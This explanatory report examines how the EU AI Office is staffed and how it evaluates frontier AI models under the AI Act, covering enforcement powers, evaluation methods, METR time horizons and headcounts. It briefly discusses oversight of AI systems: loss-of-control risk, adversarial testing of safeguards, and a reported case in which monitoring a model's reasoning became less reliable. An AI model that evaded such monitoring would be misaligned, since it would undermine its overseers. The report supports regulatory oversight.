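# Staffing the EU AI Office: contract staff, outside contractors and the capacity of public bodies to oversee frontier AI

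## What does the AI Office have to oversee, and with what powers?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that enforces the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The EU adopted the Act in 2024. Its rules on these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by formally demanding documents, testing models and fining companies.

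The first draft of the AI Act covered only applications of AI, and lawmakers extended it to the underlying models after the public launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Act still treats models separately from AI systems. A model is the trained software that turns a prompt into text, images or other output. It becomes a system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built on models like it. The Commission alone enforces the rules on models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on systems, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026).

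### General-purpose models, frontier models and systemic risk

The legal definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. This definition is broad, so the European Commission has added a rule of thumb. According to its *General FAQ* on the guidelines for model providers, a model normally counts if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the company is based outside the EU.

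"Frontier model" is the common name for one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The nearest legal category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Systemic risk means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause and that can spread through all the products built on them. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

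Under Article 51 of the Act, as published in the European Commission's online edition, a model can enter this category in two ways. Either it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, or the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model crosses the threshold or will cross it. In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones and should be exempt from the extra duties. The Commission must then accept or reject the argument.

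Even the list of models to oversee depends on technical judgement. The computing threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities. It is also fixed until the Commission amends it, so the legal category can include models that fell behind the frontier some time ago.

### What providers have to do

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give usable information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless their model poses systemic risk.

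Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm or break its rules. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft and misuse.

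The provider tests the model, and the AI Office judges whether the testing was good enough. This is less work than testing every model from scratch, but it is still difficult because the Office must judge the testing against the state of the art, which the companies it supervises do much to set.

The Act does not specify what an adequate risk assessment involves, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides that detail. Independent experts drafted the Code in consultation with companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk, so it is relevant to just a handful of companies.

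Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

Providers have good reason to sign the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, and the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow it. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. In its *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the Commission says it expects such a company to explain its measures, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's, and warns that the company may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission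 must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The Code also saves the regulator work. Officials can compare what a signatory does with a text they already know, whereas for a company that hasn't signed, they first have to understand a different safety regime and then decide whether it is as good as the Code's.

### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. Unlike the European Medicines Agency, it has no legal standing of its own. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the AI Office in the law counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024 and, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, unveiled it on 29 May that year. Its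 staff work under the Commission's staff rules, and the Commission decides any fines on providers.

Enforcement is only part of its job. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page names six units:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- AI Regulation and Compliance (unit A.2, the "compliance unit" from here on)
- AI Safety (unit A.3, the "safety unit")
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
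- AI in Health and Life Science

Most of these exist to promote AI or coordinate policy on it. The compliance and safety units are mainly responsible for enforcement. They had 72 of the Office's 145 staff in July 2026, according to figures a Commission official provided for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

The compliance unit coordinates how authorities apply and enforce the Act across the EU, works with the member states and contributes to investigations of possible infringements, according to the law firm CMS. The safety unit deals with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control in the most advanced models, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. A serious case would need both units, since the first roughly covers whether a provider has met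 its legal duties and the second whether the model is dangerous.

Alongside its units, the Office has a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office and can send it a "qualified alert" when its members see a systemic risk.

### From dialogue to fines

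The AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve for cases where talks are not enough. In the first year of the obligations, providers had to comply but the Commission could not yet punish them. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

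The AI Office's formal powers escalate, starting with monitoring under Article 89. The Office checks whether providers follow the rules, and it can use information from other sources as well as from the providers. Under the same article, companies that build products on a model may complain to the European Commission if they think its provider has broken the rules. People who work with providers can use a whistleblower tool, and the scientific panel can issue alerts.

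The next power is to request information. Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the documentation a provider has to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

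Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the panel. It must consult the AI Board first. The Commission may then request access to the model through an API, the interface other software uses to send queries to a model, or by further technical means, including source code. It may also appoint independent experts to run the evaluation on its behalf.

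After that, the Commission can request corrective measures under Article 93. It can tell a provider to meet the general duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU, or require it to reduce a systemic risk. As a last resort, it can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can sometimes avoid such a measure by offering its own commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

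Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only where an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". This condition matters a lot for staffing, because the Commission cannot use the power without a credible evaluation. Restricting or withdrawing a model does not carry the same condition and need only be necessary and appropriate, but the Commission would probably struggle to defend its decision in court if it withdrew a major model from the market without test results.

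Fines are the last step, but the Commission can impose them for a failure at any earlier one. Under Article 101, the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million, and for a company with €100 billion in sales it is €3 billion. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds include breaking the substantive rules, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, refusing access for an evaluation, and failing to carry out a corrective measure. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so the Commission's technical case has to withstand challenges from the company's engineers and lawyers.

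### More work since July 2026

Just before these powers took effect, the EU enlarged the Office's remit through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The package postponed some duties for companies and moved the supervision of certain AI systems from the member states to Brussels. The amended text (the European Commission's *Article 75*) makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model, where the system and the model come from the same provider or corporate group. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

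The AI Office therefore oversees ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its underlying models. If an unrelated software firm builds a recruitment tool on the same models, a national authority oversees that tool. The rule for systems built on a provider's own models has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

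The Office must enforce a different set of rules for the systems it has taken over. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, from social scoring to apps that "undress" people in photographs. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency duties, and rules for high-risk uses such as CV-sorting and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027. These rules have little to do with biological weapons or loss of control, and enforcing them requires partly different expertise.

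The Omnibus also gave the Office procedural work. Providers of high-risk systems in the Office's remit will report serious incidents to it. When a national authority asks the Office to look into a suspected infringement, the Office has four months to say whether it will act. If a high-risk system needs an outside check before it goes on sale, the Office is responsible for that check. However, the Commission must delegate the testing to accredited bodies, which the provider pays.

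In return, the Office received stronger powers, but only over AI systems. Under the new Article 75a (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them. The Office may bring in external experts and auditors, and if it finds non-compliance, it can charge the company the full cost of supervision, including staff time. Articles 91 to 93 give it no comparable right to enter a model provider's offices or charge the provider for supervision. National authorities have to help with inspections, but they may not reduce the Office's workload much. Marcelin notes that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight of the 27 member states.

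People who follow the Office already disagree about what it should prioritise. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its small staff on the few providers with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Bertuzzi's article against focusing entirely on cyberattacks and loss of control and neglecting fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, cited the Office's "lack of capacities" and wanted it to follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators.

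The Commission is responding to the shortage partly by recruiting contract agents, who are EU employees on fixed terms, although press reports often call them "contractors". It also pays outside contractors, organisations whose people never join its staff, to model risks and build tests. The rest of this report examines who does this work and whether they are able to do it.

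## Why would a regulator need its own technical staff?

A regulator needs technical staff because the companies it oversees know far more about their models than it does. Economists call this information asymmetry. The provider has trained the model, seen it fail, and chosen which tests to run and when to stop. The AI Office mostly sees the report the provider writes afterwards.

The Code of Practice closes only part of this gap. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Code specifies the stages of development at which signatories must disclose something, but lets providers decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

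Providers can leave a lot out of their public safety reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against a list of what readers need to know about tests for chemical and biological risks. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed of their time, but all three failed seven of the 23 criteria. For instance, none gave a sample question or specified what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. These reports predate the Code, and the AI Office can demand more than the public sees, but its officials have to know what to demand.

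### Where the work needs technical judgement

Technical staff can help a regulator ask companies for specific information. An official who asks for "all safety testing" may get thousands of pages, but will get something usable by asking which version of the model the company tested, how many attempts it allowed and whether the safeguards were switched on. Officials also can't ask about a model they have never heard of. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how regulators cannot independently find out which models companies use in-house or what those models can do.

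Missing tests are harder to spot than bad ones. A safety report can be accurate about everything it covers and still omit the test that matters most, and to notice the gap, a reader needs an independent idea of what the model might be able to do. For example, some companies report results only for models with safeguards in place. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), this makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone gets around the safeguards.

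Officials must also decide whether a fix works. Suppose a provider retrains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the AI Office tests it with the prompts that caused the trouble. Even if the model refuses them all, someone still has to try reworded versions, because the fix may work only on the original prompts. Sometimes officials must judge whether one safeguard can replace another. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI reported that monitoring the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder and less reliable. The company released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. A regulator has to understand both safeguards to accept or reject that reasoning.

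### How to read a model evaluation

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 criteria for reporting one. Their standard covers question-and-answer tests on chemistry and biology, but most of it also applies to tests for other dangers.

An evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which sets out who might do harm, by what route and how the model would help. In one example from the standard, a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous biological agent. The group's main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill, so the evaluation tests whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work. A reviewer who knows no biology might accept a test of textbook knowledge instead, which would show little about whether the model can make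 up for that lack of skill.

The tasks have to stand in for the scenario, and small changes in their format can hide differences in capability. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions in a format where the model picks the one right answer from several options. It scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1, so the new model seemed no more capable. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, where they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format had reached their ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but only a reader who knew the test would have seen why it mattered.

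Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A model that gets one attempt and no tools may fail tasks it could otherwise solve, so its low score partly reflects how hard the testers tried. Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model may decline a task it can do. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, preferring to overstate the model's ability rather than understate it. Another company could count them as failures and report a much lower score for the same model.

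Interpreting a score also requires a human baseline, the result that people get on the same tasks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. They acknowledge that the humans had taken the harder version of the virology test, which makes that comparison flawed.

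Then someone has to grade the answers. Multiple-choice answers are simple to grade, but a laboratory plan or a piece of attack code needs an expert or another AI model to grade it. A reader of the report should check whether anyone compared the AI grader with human ones, and whether the published figure is an average or the best of several runs, since neither is clear from a figure like "40%" alone.

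The final step is to infer risk from the score. McCaslin and colleagues imagine, in another example, a tester who declares in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence against a dangerous ability. The tester reasons that multiple-choice questions are much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that fails the test would surely fail in the laboratory too. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of danger and calls for more testing. An untrained reader could easily apply the same logic to a very difficult test, where a low score is much less reassuring.

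### An invented example

Suppose a provider tests whether its model can carry out the steps of a cyberattack. The provider's safety policy treats a success rate of 50% as the danger threshold. The model solves 20 of 50 tasks, or 40%, and the provider reports that it is below the threshold. (The company, the test and all the numbers here are invented.)

The 50 tasks are a sample of all the tasks an attacker might face, so the score has a margin of error, like an opinion poll. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

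p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of tasks. With a score of 0.4 on 50 tasks, the margin is nearly 14 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 26% to 54%. The provider therefore cannot rule out a true success rate above 50%.

An official notices this and asks for a bigger test. The model now solves 80 of 200 tasks. The score is still 40%, but the interval has narrowed to 33–47%, and the model appears safely below the threshold. A colleague then asks how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. It had one attempt and no tools. The provider repeats the test with better elicitation, and the model solves 120 of the 200 tasks.

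| Test | Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval | Compared with the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 50 | 40% | 26% to 54% | Cannot rule out danger |
| More tasks | 80 of 200 | 40% | 33% to 47% | Appears safe |
| Better elicitation | 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% | Above the threshold |

The earlier reassurance was wrong, although the arithmetic was correct, and adding tasks made it look more certain. The interval of 33% to 47% was a fair estimate of how the model would do on more tasks of the same kind under the same conditions, but it didn't measure what the model could do under better conditions.

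The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which someone has to check by reading them. If the 200 tasks were really 40 tasks in five near-identical versions, the sample could give little more information than 40 tasks, and the interval would widen to about 25% to 55%.

### Tests go out of date

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracks their progress with a measure it calls the time horizon. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), defines this as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

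METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year. If the AI Office needs six months to commission and build a test, horizons will have roughly tripled by the time the test is ready.

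A fixed set of tasks can't keep up with this for long, because once models solve nearly all of them, the test no longer separates a strong model from a much stronger one. METR has had this problem. In January 2026, it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By early March the set was nearly saturated, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

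A regulator can use an easy test to rule out danger only while models fail it. Once models start passing, the regulator needs harder, more realistic tests, which take more time and skill to build and interpret.

Critics have questioned how informative METR's figures are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI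 are Wrong* (2026) that models do far worse on real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

So the trend is more reliable than the level, but a regulator needs the level to decide whether a particular model has crossed a danger threshold.

AI models can't yet take over the design of new tests. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This may change, since METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

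### The intelligent customer

The AI Office can buy tests from outside contractors instead of building its own, as a later section describes, but it still has to decide what to order and whether to accept what it gets. An "intelligent customer" is a buyer of technical work who knows enough to specify it, supervise it and judge the result.

Suppose an outside contractor had run the 200-task test in the invented example for the AI Office. If the contract didn't mention elicitation, the contractor could deliver the 40% score on time and within the specification. Only a buyer who understood elicitation would have put it in the contract or sent the result back. Hiring a second contractor to check the first would help, but if the two disagreed, someone at the Office would have to decide which was right. That person could be a permanent official or a contract agent, as long as they work for the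 Office and understand the dispute.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses a distinction by the scholars Harry Collins and Robert Evans between interactional expertise, which is enough knowledge to hold a credible conversation with the people who build a system, and contributory expertise, which is the ability to build one. The paper argues that AI governance relies on interactional expertise, which becomes less adequate as systems become more capable and more opaque.

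This argument is theoretical, and the invented example suggests that conversational expertise can still achieve a lot. Staff who have never trained a model can still ask how many attempts it had. Judging whether the improved elicitation was good enough is much harder, and for that the Office probably needs at least a few people who have built evaluations themselves.

### The case for relying on the firm's evidence

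A serious argument holds that a regulator needn't try to match the expertise of a company's engineers. Companies have much of the expertise, so they can design the safeguards and show that they work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for California's frontier AI law, which lets companies choose their risk management practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and has public bodies verify it. Officials who write detailed technical rules too early could lock in practices that don't work.

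The AI Act also puts much of the burden on the provider, since the AI Office can object to an inadequate evaluation without proving that the model is dangerous. The fines for misleading answers give even the largest companies a reason to answer carefully.

Checking work is often easier than doing it. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that anyone can download and verify by computer in minutes, as Taylor notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). Checklists can also make safety reports easier to check. Reed and colleagues found that each of 16 of their 23 criteria was at least partly met by at least one of the three companies they studied. An official could therefore hold each company to the best that its rivals already do, without inventing a standard.

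A regulator can also get expertise and information from people outside it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent auditors with access to confidential material, partly so that society doesn't have to rely entirely on governments' expertise. The regulator could then spend its time supervising a few auditing firms. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, along with protection for whistleblowers, who may know about a worrying test result that no outsider would think to ask for.

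These arguments are strongest where evidence is easy to check, and most safety evidence isn't. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing body and now runs an AI company, says verification works in mathematics but lags in fields such as engineering and biotechnology. Reed and colleagues used a checklist with a detailed scoring guide and still found subjective judgement unavoidable. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. The checklist also measures how well a company describes a test, so a bad test can score highly if its description is complete.

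Anthropic gave METR extensive access so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Other experts therefore can't fully check METR's conclusions. The AI Office can legally demand documents, so it might see more of the evidence. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. An official without technical training would have to rely on someone else's interpretation.

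Auditors can't fill this gap yet. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Today's best practice is at the lowest, where auditors depend more on what the company tells them. Experienced assessors also tend to work with both companies and regulators. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which give it access to their models, and it also provides technical assistance to the AI Office.

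Even when a company bears the burden of proof, someone has to judge whether its proof is good enough. The Commission bears the burden itself when it fines a provider or orders one to reduce a systemic risk. If its staff can't assess the evidence themselves, the company's submission may be the most persuasive analysis they have. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a similar problem in the United States, where agency lawyers concentrate on detailed technical submissions from regulated industries because these preview the arguments the lawyers may face in court.

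Technical staff aren't enough on their own. Taylor recalls that his "small, excellent team" had neither the funding nor the access to work alongside the frontier companies. Martino Lena adds that extra experts would still be grading against standards set by providers, and that expertise can't settle what should count as harmful. The AI Office can reasonably leave most of the testing to companies and auditors, so it needs far fewer specialists than they do. But those few must be able to catch an error like the one in the invented example, where the company drew the wrong conclusion from correct figures.

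## Who works in the compliance and safety units, and on what terms?

The AI Office recruited its first technology specialists as contract agents, and it now wants to hire about 40 more people on similar terms. The Commission employs contract agents directly on fixed-term contracts, although the press often calls them "contractors".

### Who employs whom

The Office can draw on five kinds of worker:

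| Kind of worker | Employer | Duration | Role and authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | The Commission | Open-ended career | Can hold any post, including management |
| Temporary agent | The Commission | One to three years, then one extension of up to two years | Fills a vacant post or does highly specialised work, and can lead a team |
| Contract agent | The Commission | One year at first, up to six in total | Does specialist or support work under the supervision of officials or temporary agents |
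| Seconded national expert | Usually a national administration, which keeps paying the salary | Normally up to four years | Works alongside Commission staff |
| Outside contractor | Its people work for the contractor itself | As long as the procurement contract runs | Delivers the services in the contract |

The European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2025), a vacancy notice for a team leader in the compliance unit, sets out the terms for temporary agents. The team leader would supervise lawyers, policy officers and technical experts working on the rules for high-risk AI systems. Permanent officials and people who had already passed an EU recruitment competition had priority, and the Commission could hire a temporary agent only if none of them was suitable.

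The same notice describes contract agents as extra capacity for specialised fields where the Commission has too few officials, and for some administrative and manual work. They don't occupy posts listed in the EU budget, so the Commission can hire them without creating new posts, though it still needs money to pay them.

Seconded national experts are on loan, usually from a member state's administration. The European Commission (2025) advertised for one in the Office's unit for innovation and policy coordination. Secondment is a cheap way to get expertise, but it depends on national administrations having AI specialists to spare.

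Only the Commission can fine a provider, but staff in these units do the work that leads up to the decision. A contract agent may read a provider's documents, test its model and join the team that builds a case against it. A specialist on a one-year contract could therefore do much of the technical analysis behind a decision that a permanent official presents and defends.

### The July 2026 call

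In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for contract-agent jobs in the AI Office's enforcement team. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) puts the number of jobs at about 40 over 2027, mainly in the compliance and safety units. Applications closed on 8 September 2026.

The Commission is looking for four profiles. Technology specialists will build tools and benchmarks, evaluate models and systems, and help to investigate possible infringements. Legal officers will work on investigations, guidelines and codes of practice. Operations specialists will track what each provider has sent, what it has yet to send and which deadlines it has missed. They may also manage procurement, so some contract agents could supervise outside contractors. Paralegals, the only profile in a lower job category, will manage case files and do a first review of the evidence.

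For technology specialists, the call lists ten sub-profiles:

- machine learning specialists, who know how companies train large models and build agents
- software engineers
- sociotechnical specialists, who run experiments and surveys on AI's effects on society
- security specialists, who know how to protect a model from theft and how attackers use AI
- safety specialists, who evaluate models, try to get around their safeguards and study their inner workings
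- technical project managers
- audit and compliance specialists
- risk-area specialists, in fields such as loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- infrastructure specialists, who understand AI chips and the supply chain behind them
- foresight and quantitative analysts, who forecast what AI will be able to do and study the economics of the industry

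These are the right skills for the work. A safety specialist would probably ask how many attempts a model had in a test, and a risk-area specialist could say whether the tasks resembled a real attack. But the list is long for so few jobs. Even if all 40 went to technologists, there would be four for each sub-profile, and some will go to lawyers, operations staff and paralegals.

Entry requirements differ by profile. A legal officer needs a master's degree in law and at least two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. That experience must include hands-on compliance work or investigations, either at a public authority or on behalf of the companies it regulates. The call sets no minimum number of years for technology specialists, which is sensible because a recent PhD graduate may know current models better than a manager with 20 years in software.

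All candidates must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. They must also pass a European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) test for contract staff.

To apply, candidates register in EPSO's database and fill in the AI Office's own form. The Commission stores the forms and searches them whenever a job comes up. It may then invite the best matches to an interview or to a computer-based multiple-choice test. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a job offer.

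The contracts last one year at first and can be extended to six years in total. The staff are legally classed as "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", although their work of evaluating models and investigating companies is central to enforcement.

The 40 jobs are also an estimate rather than a commitment. They depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission reserves the right to postpone, change or cancel the recruitment. Someone who joins in 2027 will come up for their first renewal in 2028, the first year of the new long-term budget.

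At the end of July, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the 40 advertised jobs, since both figures describe new enforcement staff and became public at about the same time, but this is a guess because neither the Associated Press nor the Commission links the two. If they are the same jobs, the story is misleading about when the new staff will arrive. It describes a "new team" that the EU rolled out that Friday, but the advertised jobs were still open to applicants and will start in 2027.

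### How many people work there

From the start, the Commission planned for an office of 140 people. When it announced the Office's structure in May 2024, it still had to recruit about 80 of them (Kroet, Euronews, 2024). The other 60 already worked for the Commission. According to *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024), the hope was to fill the remaining places by the end of 2025.

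Progress on staffing was slow at first. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) counted around 85 staff in December 2024, of whom only about 30 were working on the AI Act. Voss complained that the Commission had promised 80 extra people to implement the Act but was spreading them across the whole Office, including units for international coordination and "AI for societal good".

By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which would have brought the total to about 160. The following July it had 145, so it must have recruited fewer people than planned, lost some of its staff, or both.

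In 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised concern about AI and cybersecurity, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. She said most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission's digital department and its cybersecurity unit.

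Lower figures for the safety unit appeared just before enforcement began. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people, while Politis gave 71 for the compliance and safety units together. In late September the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, as summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

| Date | Whole Office | Enforcement staff | Source |
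|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 planned, about 80 of them still to be recruited | Not given | Kroet |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 working on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | Not given | 36 in the safety unit | Stan |
| July 2026 | Not given | 71 in both units | Politis |
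| July 2026 | 145 | 72 in both units | Commission official, in Soares |
| September 2026 | Not given | About 40 in the safety unit | New York Times, in Uuk |

The difference between 71 and 72 is trivial, but the one between 36 and "over 40" is larger for such a small unit. It could reflect departures or a different way of counting vacancies, trainees and seconded experts. The safest estimate is around 40 people in the safety unit and just over 70 in the two units combined.

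Not all the staff in these two units work on frontier models. If the safety unit has 36 people, the compliance unit has about 35, and the 2025 vacancy notice gives the compliance unit other duties as well. The unit works with national authorities, provides the secretariat for the AI Board, follows the work on technical standards, runs a service desk for companies, and coordinates the administration of the whole Office's staff and money.

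The Office has even fewer technical staff. Transformer reports that it hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Virkkunen says a majority of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. In a unit of 40, that would be at least 21 people, many of whom are probably among the 27. The Office therefore seems to have at most a few dozen technical specialists working on general-purpose models.

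Voss's complaint is still partly justified. The Office has grown by about 85 people since the Commission set it up, but only about half of its staff work in the two units that do most of the enforcement. If the Commission fills all 40 new jobs and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people, a little over half of the 200 that Voss wanted.

### Why specialists are hard to hire and keep

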